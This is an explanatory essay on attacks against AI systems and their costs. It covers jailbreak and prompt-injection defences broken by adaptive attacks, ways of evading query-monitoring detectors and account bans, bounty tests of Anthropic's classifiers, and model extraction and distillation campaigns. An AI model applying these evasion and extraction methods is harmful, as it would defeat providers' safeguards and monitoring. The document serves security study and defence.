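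Hidden gradients can make a model look safer against an attacker who has the weights than against one who doesn't. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, reports this for models trained to resist the single-step gradient attack. That ranking must be wrong, because an attacker with the weights can also run every black-box attack, so the white-box attack in the test was too weak. The digit experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues shows a slight sign of the same problem. A direct attack on their resistant model produced 17.9 percent errors, while adversarial images made using the ordinary model produced 19.6 percent.

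Training on stronger, multi-step attacks reduces the underlying weakness. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier for small colour photographs in this way. It labelled 46 percent of images correctly under their strongest attack with the weights and 64 percent under attacks made without them. Keeping the weights secret therefore raised accuracy under attack by 18 percentage points, but the classifier still mislabelled more than a third of the images.

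### Language models

Gradients are less useful for text. A language model takes tokens as input, and an attacker can replace one token with another but cannot change a token slightly. The gradient gives only a rough guide to which replacements might help, so the attacker has to try many of them.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues used this approach in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They added a short suffix to requests that a model would normally refuse, and used gradients to adjust the suffix until the model complied. They worked on open-weight models and reported that some suffixes also succeeded on hosted models whose weights they did not have. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the search took 500 steps of 512 trials each, or 256,000 trials, to produce a 20-token suffix. Running that many trials is practical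 on an attacker's own copy but would be conspicuous on a hosted service.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text. They tested a fixed, ready-made attack on several newer models. It succeeded in 30 percent of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 35 percent on Llama 3.3 70B and none on GPT-5 Mini, while an automated search that adapted to each model reached 100, 100 and 75 percent. These results show how poorly a single prepared text can transfer between models. However, the fixed attack was a template, and the researchers did not measure whether suffixes made with gradients transfer to newer models, so that remains an open question.

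The study mainly tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to do what its maker forbids. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads on a user's behalf. The defences included protective prompts, extra training, separate detectors, and tests that attackers were not supposed to know about. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

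The study used a gradient attack on only one defence, a protective prompt called RPO, where it succeeded 96 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning, in which an attacking language model improves through repeated attempts, reached 98 percent on the same defence. That attack did not need the weights, but its scoring used the probability that the target gave to a chosen harmful answer, which many hosted services do not reveal. People did not attack RPO, so the study does not compare gradient attacks, automated search and people on the same defences. The result is good evidence that an attacker could break RPO without gradients, but weak evidence about which method is generally best.

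In 29 prompt-injection scenarios, an automated search with up to 800 queries per scenario succeeded in 69 percent. Participants in a competition with $20,000 in prizes collectively succeeded in all 29. More than 500 people took part, while the search had one run at each scenario. Only three people attempted every scenario. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search. A single automated run was therefore about as good as a capable individual, and the crowd's advantage came partly from its size.

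The search also had more information than many real attackers would. Nasr and colleagues explain that if the only feedback were success or failure, there would be no way to identify failed attempts that were close to working, and the search would become essentially random. Their program therefore read the target's replies, and another language model rated each attempt from 1 to 10. Against detectors, the program also received the detector's confidence score. A service that returns the same refusal every time withholds most of this information. But withholding the confidence score gives little protection if the detector is a published model, as three of the four in the study were, because an attacker can run a private copy and read the score there.

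Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker even without access to its internals. MELON, one of the secret-test defences, runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy request and checks whether it takes the same actions. Without any information about this test, the search beat MELON 76 percent of the time on Llama 3.3 70B. Once the attacker knew the design, the search soon found text that behaved differently in the second run, and the success rate rose to 95 percent. MELON therefore fell short of Kerckhoffs's principle, because its security depended partly on attackers not knowing a design that its inventors had published.

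Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They argue that a defence offers no real security if a day on a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it. Eykholt and colleagues object that testing with unlimited queries, and often full access to the model, is unrealistic for most working systems, whose operators can notice the probing and stop it. Unlimited trials are the right assumption for a model that ships to customers, but they overstate what an attacker can do when every trial passes through a monitored service.

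Eykholt and colleagues illustrate their objection with a published attack on a hospital system that looks for improper access to patient records. The attack assumed that a doctor or nurse had the detector's weights and could see some or all of the access logs. When the attacker could see only 30 percent of the logs, the success rate of the requests meant to hide the improper access fell from 100 to 25 percent. Even 30 percent of the logs came to about 24,700 requests a week, but Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor working every day would see about 140.

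## What it costs to probe a service that keeps logs and bans accounts

The operator of a hosted service can log queries, link them to accounts, score them for signs of an attack, slow or block the suspicious ones, and ban the worst accounts. The operator can then use the recorded attempts to help retrain the filter, and the cycle repeats. A failure early in the cycle weakens every later step.

### From the log to the ban

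A log is useful only if the provider keeps it for longer than an attack takes. Privacy rules may forbid that, and some business customers pay for contracts that bar the provider from recording their queries. The provider can still check each of those queries as it arrives, but cannot later compare it with others. If the contract allows, the provider can instead store a fingerprint of each query, a short code that shows whether two queries were alike without containing their text or image.

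The operator also has to work out which queries come from the same person. An email address is easy to replace, so many services ask for a phone number or payment card and compare network addresses. Attackers get around these checks by buying or stealing accounts. A stolen account has a history of ordinary use, and banning it also punishes its owner. Attackers also spread queries across networks of fraudulent accounts so that no single account stands out. People have used such networks for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers and training another model on them.

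Some filters score each query separately, while others look for a suspicious series of queries. Eykholt and colleagues tested the second kind. They had trained a classifier of small photographs to resist attacks, but Square Attack fooled it after about 72 queries on average. Many of these queries were nearly identical, so the researchers added a detector called Blacklight, which fingerprints each query and raises an alarm if it closely matches one of the previous 50. Blacklight caught 87 of 100 attacks, after an average of about 22 queries.

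Attackers can hide the similarity by sending unrelated images between the probes. With 15 rounds of filler after each round of the attack, Blacklight still caught 81 of 100 attacks. But with more than 35 rounds, the earlier probes had dropped out of its memory, and nearly every attack succeeded. Since an undetected attack took about 15 rounds, this amounts to about 540 filler images. The attacker has to guess how long the detector's memory is, and guessing too low triggers an alarm.

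An attacker with many accounts can instead send one probe from each. To catch this, the operator has to compare every query with those of all other users, which risks false alarms. Eykholt and colleagues ran Blacklight on three standard collections totalling 132,467 images and voice recordings, and it raised no false alarms. But people on a real photo service upload the same popular picture thousands of times, which could trigger them. More sophisticated attacks have also appeared. Eykholt and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Feng and others, whose title describes such defences as "not yet secure against black-box attacks".

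A rate limit slows an attack even if the operator cannot recognise it. X, formerly Twitter, allows 2,400 posts a day, so an attack that needed 660,000 posts would take one account 275 days. But the limit has to be high enough for the busiest honest users, and an attacker with 275 accounts could finish in a day.

A service must also decide how many violations lead to a ban. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, Meta stops an account from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, with stronger measures after that. X suspends accounts for repeated violations but doesn't give a number, which the researchers guess is between five and ten. A lower threshold would stop attackers sooner but also catch more honest users whose posts the filter wrongly flagged.

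To retrain the filter, the operator needs examples of queries that got past it, which the filter did not flag. The operator has to find them by searching the later queries of accounts that had flagged attempts. This is impossible if the service kept no log or if the attacker switched accounts before succeeding.

### The price of a flag

Studies of attacks on classifiers usually count all queries equally. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this understates the cost of attacking a service that penalizes bad queries, and propose this formula instead:

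cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Q_total is the number of queries, and Q_flagged is the number that the filter marks as bad. Every query costs c₀, which covers fees, bandwidth and any delay from a rate limit. A flagged query costs an additional c_flagged because it brings the account closer to a ban. Q_flagged includes harmless images that the filter flags by mistake, such as a photograph of a puppy, but not indecent images that it misses.

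In their tests on ResNet-50, a query counted as flagged if it returned the label that the attacker wanted to avoid. HopSkipJump appears twice, once for each way of limiting the change to the image:

| Attack | What was limited | Median queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Overall distance | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | Overall distance | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | Overall distance | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
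| HopSkipJump | Overall distance | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | Change to each value | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | Change to each value | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Under Meta's limit of seven violations per account, even RayS would use up 35 accounts on one image. A large share of queries are flagged because these attacks search along the decision boundary, where a small change in a random direction is about as likely to land on the flagged side as on the other.

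An attacker can trigger fewer flags by approaching the boundary from the safe side. Suppose the boundary lies somewhere along a line of 10,000 steps between an image that passes and the original, which does not. A binary search finds it in about 14 queries, of which about seven are flagged. If the attacker starts at the safe end and moves one step at a time, only one query is flagged, but the search may take 10,000 queries. A compromise is to move 100 steps at a time until the first flag, then go back and search the last 100 steps one at a time. This triggers two flags and takes at most about 200 queries. Debenedetti and colleagues compare the task to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, with only a few eggs to use.

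The quieter versions of the attacks drew 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flags, but the number of extra queries they needed varied greatly. The quieter RayS drew about 103 flags instead of 244 and made about 390 unflagged queries instead of 328. Because it made fewer queries in total, it is better than the original even if a flagged query is no worse for the attacker than an unflagged one. A version that also used the two-stage search drew 1.8 times fewer flags than the original and made 8 percent fewer unflagged queries.

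HopSkipJump was much harder to make quiet, because 93 percent of its queries test random directions at the boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues had to replace that part with an older method that measures the distance to the boundary in each direction. Flags fell from 953 to about 610, but unflagged queries rose to 1.1 million from about 800. By these counts, the quieter version saves money only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an unflagged one. The researchers estimate from Meta's and X's policies that the real ratio is 1,000 to 10,000, so the quieter attack could be cheaper or more expensive than the original.

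*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) criticised these quieter attacks for giving almost no weight to unflagged queries. In its example, an attacker on X loses an account after ten flags and opens a new one whenever the daily limit of 2,400 posts runs out. An attack with 100 flagged and a million unflagged queries would use ten accounts for the flagged queries and about 400 for the others. The counts for the quieter HopSkipJump suggest about 190,000 unflagged queries per 100 flags, which would still take nearly 80 accounts. The attacker could avoid opening most of these accounts by waiting for the limit to reset each day.

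Their framework lets the attacker set c, the cost of a flagged query relative to an unflagged one. The search then divides each interval in the ratio 1 to c. With c = 9, the first query is a tenth of the way across the interval from the safe end, so it has a 10 percent chance of being flagged if the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere. With c = 1, the method is a binary search, and as c grows it approaches the single-step search. At c = 1,000, a binary search costs about 2.5 times as much as this method.

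To estimate a direction, Salmani and colleagues run random tests from a point moved slightly into the safe region. Fewer tests are then flagged, and the calculation gives each flagged test more weight to compensate. This keeps the efficient part of HopSkipJump that the earlier quiet version had to replace. In some settings, the total cost was up to 40 percent lower than with existing attacks.

Most of these results come from laboratory classifiers. Debenedetti and colleagues also ran RayS on 200 images against a commercial detector of indecent pictures, which was much harder to fool. One likely reason is that a real service accepts only ordinary image files, where rounding erases very small changes. The final changes were noticeable but did not alter what the pictures showed. The original attack drew a median of 172 flags and the quieter one 79. The commercial service imposed no penalty for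 flags, but the researchers calculate that under a policy like Meta's, the original attack would have needed 25 accounts and the quieter one 12. An attacker who waited out the one-day restrictions would need somewhat fewer.

### Tests on AI safeguards

Companies that host language models have built filters of this kind to stop users from getting help with weapons. Anthropic's version, called Constitutional Classifiers, originally used one classifier to check what users sent and another to check the model's replies. Anthropic trained both on examples that language models wrote from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content.

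Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on most of the forbidden questions in a field. Someone who needs help with many steps of a process would find such a method much more useful than a single successful prompt. According to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts*, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours on the task in two months, with rewards of up to $15,000. None of them got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. But they were attacking a prototype, which could more easily be strict because it didn't have to be usable. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that it refused too many harmless queries and was expensive to run.

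Later tests of the two-classifier design did find universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless by itself. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. This is the retraining step of the defender's cycle, although the company changed the design as well as the training.

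The four systems in the study protected different Claude models, and testers attacked each of them with eight forbidden questions. A high-risk flaw is an attack that answered more than five of the questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The last column counts attacks that answered all eight:

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | All eight answered |
|---|---|---|---|
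| Separate checks on input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Replies checked in context | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

In the final system, a lightweight probe reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious cases to a stronger classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system needs about 1 percent more computing. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find.

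Cunningham and colleagues call these the strongest results of the four systems, but too few flaws were found to rank the systems with confidence. If the final system had been as weak as the two-stage one, testers would have had about a 48 percent chance of finding no more than one flaw in 198,000 attempts. If it had been as weak as the original design, the chance would have been about 12 percent. The count of zero for the two-stage system also covers only the bounty programme. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

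Evading a filter can also make the answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of the disguises on difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and 32 percent with the other. Defenders should not rely on this loss, because *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

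Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. They collected 67 known techniques and combined them into 1,000 random attacks, plus 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They ran these against four hosted models in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in one field.

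| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert's choice | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 per field |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 per field |

The estimate multiplies the price per attempt by the number of attacks tried and the number of attempts per attack. It assumes the attacker saves money by first trying each attack on eight requests, then fully testing only those that work on at least four. For chemical weapons, this screening reduced the estimate for Grok 4.5 from $719 to $102. The estimates also account for many successful attacks being near-copies of one another.

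Timm and colleagues are 95 percent confident that finding a universal jailbreak among attacks of this kind, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. This lower limit is the same for both models, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on biological weapons, where the tests also found none, so it can't be used to tell which of these safeguards is stronger. Timm and colleagues also didn't test attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which had been the most successful automated attacks against published defences.

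These prices cover only query fees, the first part of the cost formula (Q_total · c₀). They leave out the cost of accounts lost to bans, and they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

### Adding the cost of accounts

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an automated attack on one hosted system took about 660,000 queries and cost $330, or about a twentieth of a cent per query (c₀). The attack drew many flags and ran on accounts exempt from bans.

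The cost of using ordinary accounts depends on three assumptions. Suppose that half the queries were flagged, each account cost $1, and each was banned after ten flags. The attacker would collect 330,000 flags and use up 33,000 accounts, which would cost $33,000, a hundred times the bill for the queries. Each flag would therefore add ten cents in account costs, which is the value of c_flagged in the formula and 200 times c₀.

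The cost changes in proportion to each assumption. If accounts cost ten cents each, the attacker would pay $3,300. At $1 an account, the cost would also be $3,300 if only one query in 20 were flagged. It would be $165,000 if the operator instead banned accounts after two flags rather than ten. A well-funded attacker could afford any of these sums, so bans alone might not stop the attack. But opening tens of thousands of accounts takes time and leaves traces, such as shared payment cards or network addresses, and an operator who links the accounts can ban them together before they reach their tenth flag.

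The institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across traffic, because checking one exchange at a time does not reliably stop this kind of attack. A provider can look for these patterns only in traffic it is allowed to keep, so it cannot monitor customers with no-retention contracts this way unless it can at least keep counts or fingerprints.

False alarms also limit how strict a ban can be. Anthropic's final system flagged 0.05 percent of queries when it ran alongside real traffic for a month, compared with 0.38 percent for the first version. Some of those flags were presumably correct, but suppose an honest user's queries were flagged at the same rate. Someone who sent 100 queries a day would collect ten flags in 200 days, and a business that sent 20,000 a day for its customers would collect ten every day. A provider therefore cannot ban accounts after a fixed lifetime number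 of flags. It has to let old flags expire or judge the share of queries flagged. An attacker can exploit the first rule by working slowly and the second by mixing in harmless queries.

### Rehearsing elsewhere

The cost formula counts only queries to the target, so using a surrogate model to prepare an attack raises no flags, as Debenedetti and colleagues point out.

Eykholt and colleagues describe how researchers at Silent Break Security built a surrogate for the spam filter of Proofpoint, an email security company. Proofpoint attached the filter's scores to the headers of the messages it scanned. The researchers sent many emails through the service, collected the scores and trained their own model on them. They could then work out on their own machines which messages would get through. Proofpoint scored all their test emails without penalizing them, so the monitoring that might have exposed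 the researchers was missing while they collected the scores, when it would have helped most.

If the target returns only a verdict, an attacker may have to trigger more flags to train a surrogate. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train one with harmless queries alone. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that the attacker also needs examples of what the filter rejects, and that collecting them triggers flags. Their argument is more convincing for a filter that only accepts or rejects, because nearly all harmless queries would get the same answer. They did not measure how many flags the training would trigger.

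Even without a surrogate, some attackers avoid most of the difficulty of probing. Eykholt and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and others of a working detector for phishing pages, the fake websites that collect people's passwords. The researchers found few pages designed to fool the detector, and those used blurring, cropping and misspelling instead of any published attack. Such simple tricks may need only a few attempts, too few for a rate limit or a ban to have much effect. A ban by one company also does not stop a user from trying another, and Timm and colleagues warn that people refused by one model can look for a more permissive one.

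## How enough queries can produce a copy

Each answer from a hosted model carries some information about the model. In model extraction, an attacker uses these answers to build a copy of all or part of the model, which they can then study offline. Some small models can be copied exactly with a few queries. Researchers have recovered only fragments of the weights of large language models, but a competitor can use a large model's answers to train another model that behaves similarly.

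### Solving for a small model

Logistic regression is a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. It multiplies each of its d input values by a weight, adds the results and a constant β, and turns the total z into a confidence p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Anyone who sees p can undo the last step:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + β = ln(p/(1 − p))

The attacker chose the inputs and can calculate the right-hand side, so each query gives a linear equation in the d + 1 unknown numbers. With d + 1 suitable queries, the attacker can solve for all of them. Suppose a model with two inputs has w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and β = 0.5, and an outsider sends three queries:

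| Input | Confidence returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 |

The first row gives β = 0.5. The second gives w₁ + β = 2.5, so w₁ = 2, and the third gives w₂ = −1. The outsider can then calculate that the service would return 0.8176 for the input (1, 1), without querying it. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would not have worked, because they lie on one line and reveal only the sum of the two weights.

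Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that queries could be used to copy models hosted on the commercial services of the time, which returned confidence values to many decimal places. Copying a two-class logistic model took 41 queries on average, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The number of queries does not depend on how much data the owner used for training, so a model can be cheap to copy even if it was expensive to train.

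The researchers attacked models they had trained in their own accounts. They copied two logistic models on Amazon's service with 650 and 1,485 queries, in 70 and 149 seconds. On another service, BigML, they copied two decision trees with 1,150 and 4,013 queries, in about 11 and 35 minutes. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, so an attacker can't copy it by solving equations. But each path tends to end in its own confidence value, so the attacker can change one feature of an input at a time and see when that value changes. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

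Neural networks are harder to copy because their equations are not linear. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, Tramèr and colleagues needed 11,125 queries, five per parameter, to get a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96 percent of test inputs.

A copy can also reduce the number of queries needed for other attacks. An earlier attack on a face-recognition model reconstructed recognisable pictures of people in its training data, using about 20,600 queries per face. Reconstructing all 40 faces that way would have taken about 800,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to build an approximate copy, then reconstructed all 40 faces on their own machine.

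They also warned that someone who copied a spam or malware filter could use the copy to evade the original. The researchers who built a surrogate for Proofpoint's email filter did this three years later. The public list of software vulnerabilities includes the case as CVE-2019-20634, although the filter had no programming error in the usual sense and was only reporting its scores. Their copy only had to rank emails in roughly the same order as Proofpoint's filter did.

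### One layer of a language model

A production language model has far too many parameters for these methods, and its inputs are tokens, which an attacker cannot vary by small amounts. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore targeted only the last layer in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

To choose the next token, a language model first condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to produce one score, or logit, for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. In current models h is usually a few thousand, while l can be 100,000 or more. Because all the scores are computed from only h numbers, they cannot vary freely.

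Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2, and its last layer turns the hidden state (a, b) into the scores a, b, a + b and 2a − b. One prompt leads to the state (3, 1) and the scores 3, 1, 4, 5. Another leads to (1, 2) and the scores 1, 2, 3, 0. Every other answer is a weighted sum of these two. For example, the state (4, 3) gives 4, 3, 7, 5, which is their sum. An attacker who writes the answers as rows of a matrix will never get more than two independent rows, however many prompts they send. The number of independent rows is the matrix's rank, which here equals the hidden dimension.

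In practice, rounding errors prevent any row from being an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the answers vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sharp drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values. The same calculation also yields the last layer, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns. For example, doubling every number in the layer and halving every hidden state would leave the scores unchanged, so an outsider couldn't detect it.

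No commercial service returned all the scores, but OpenAI's had two options that together revealed them. One showed the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and the other let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. The attacker adds a large bias to four tokens, which lifts them into the top five beside the token that was already most likely. All five log-probabilities include the same unknown term, which cancels when the attacker subtracts one from another. After removing the bias, the attacker knows how the four tokens' original scores compare with the fifth token's.

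Each query therefore reveals four scores. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a hidden dimension of 1,024, the full layer takes about 12.8 million queries. These were very cheap:

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
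| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission and confirmed that all five dimensions were right. The researchers did not extract the last layer of the three newer models, to keep those weights secure. They saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to reach the ones beneath it.

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. The researchers suggest that a provider could remove the bias option, replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refuse queries that ask for both a bias and log-probabilities. Each change removes something useful, because customers use these options for legitimate work, such as forcing a model to answer in a fixed format. The last change makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it, because an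 attacker can adjust the biases until one token overtakes another and work out the scores from that. The best such method took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 for the attack that uses log-probabilities.

Later work has also mostly concerned the scores. Probabilities reveal only the differences between scores, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) uses rounding errors to recover that shared amount. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding a bias of 90 to a score of 8.4 gives 98.4, but adding it to 12.4 gives 102, because the last digit no longer fits. The rounding error therefore depends on the score's actual value.

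*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026), which deals with services that return only the highest few scores, cites two 2025 papers by Golowich, Liu and Shetty. One extends the idea of low rank from single answers to sequences of them, and the other uses that structure to prove that a model can be learned from queries. But *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of 25 classes of attack on hosted models, still takes its example of exact extraction from the 2024 study. It also notes that simple text queries reliably extract system prompts, the hidden instructions that a company gives a model for a particular product. Those instructions may be a large part of what there is to copy in an application built on somebody else's model.

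### Copying behaviour through distillation

Distillation does not try to recover weights. It trains one model, the student, to give answers like those saved from another, the teacher. For each token yₜ in a saved answer to a prompt x, training reduces

−ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the student gives to that token after the prompt and the earlier tokens. If the student gave the teacher's token a 10 percent chance, the loss is 2.30, and if training raises the chance to 80 percent, the loss falls to 0.22. The student may differ from the teacher in size and design, and the teacher's weights don't enter the calculation. Hiding log-probabilities makes distillation less efficient but cannot prevent it, because the text of the answer is what customers pay for.

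AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed, and Lichtenberg (2026) describes a long-running industry debate about where standard practice ends and fraud begins.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) alleges that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, did this to its Claude models, generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, or 22 a day if spread over a month. An ordinary customer could easily exceed that rate.

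Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and it says the companies got access through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. A prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless by itself, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts shared payment methods and had synchronised timing. Anthropic says it attributed the Moonshot traffic through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and checked the timing of the MiniMax traffic against MiniMax's published product plans. It caught that campaign while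 it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

These are one company's allegations against its competitors. The post describes the evidence but includes neither the logs nor a response from the accused. Anthropic also uses the findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it has consistently supported, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). But other developers have made similar claims. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google documented attempts to extract capabilities from Gemini.

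The alleged numbers then grew. In June, Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, reported an accusation against operators linked to Alibaba. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) was accusing seven companies:

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May to July) |
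| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| SenseTime | – | no figure |

The September figures come to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, but public exposure and bans did not end the activity. Not all of the traffic counted became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies, and that Moonshot saved at least some of those replies. Such traffic is hard to recognise as distillation because real customers wrote the prompts for their own tasks.

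On 8 September, the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI issued a joint advisory on the subject. It names six companies, including StepFun, which is not on Anthropic's list, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory gives the allegation official backing, though it may rest partly on the AI companies' own records. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out the cost of distilled data. These counts don't measure how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation.

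### Making copies more expensive

Giving less detailed answers is most effective as a defense against exact extraction. When Tramèr and colleagues had only labels instead of confidence values, some attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries, although the copies still matched the originals on more than 99 percent of inputs. The increase would matter a lot to an attacker with a limited budget, but very little to one who would otherwise have paid ten cents.

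Providers have tried to make distillation harder by withholding the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, because a student model learns more from the full reasoning than from the answer alone. Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning, along with a coded reference that lets the service look up the original later in the conversation. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, started new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since stopped new accounts from editing the messages that come before Claude's reasoning, which was a common way to make the model reveal it.

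Per-account limits do little to stop a company that can buy more accounts. Alibaba's alleged campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to a second group. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) proposes detecting such campaigns from a window of traffic instead of single queries. Anthropic now tries to trace the accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. However, a ban only stops further collection, and the banned company keeps every answer it has saved.

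The agencies' advisory recommends quietly altering the answers. Providers can vary the style, shorten the reasoning, reach a correct result by different routes, or send suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. This makes the collected data less valuable and leaves the collector unsure which answers are affected. However, legitimate customers can be flagged by mistake, since one of the advisory's warning signs, round-the-clock use with no idle periods, also fits a business running automated agents. Such a customer could complain about a ban but may never find out why its answers got worse. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) aims to hinder distillation without this loss of quality.

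Identity checks raise the price of each account, and Anthropic can now require them when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. They do not help when a reseller uses a key stolen from a genuine customer. A company can also avoid the service by buying saved conversations. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors, and that MiniMax set up its own reselling business through a shell company to collect them. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the agencies recommend wider information sharing between model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, since each of these businesses sees only part of a campaign.

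### What a distilled copy lacks

A stolen file of weights behaves exactly like the original on every input, while a distilled student resembles its teacher mainly on the kinds of prompts in its training data. Researchers distinguish accuracy, which means doing a task as well as the original, from fidelity, which means giving the same answer as the original on every input, including its mistakes. Accuracy is enough for a competitor who wants a good coding model, but an attacker rehearsing on a copy also needs some fidelity, because the attack has to work on the real target too.

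A distiller can copy only what appears in the service's answers. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to collect answers about cyberattacks from Claude Fable, gave up because of that model's safeguards, and moved to an older Claude model and a competitor's model. The distiller also has to supply a student model and the computing power to train it, while someone with stolen weights can run the model without either.

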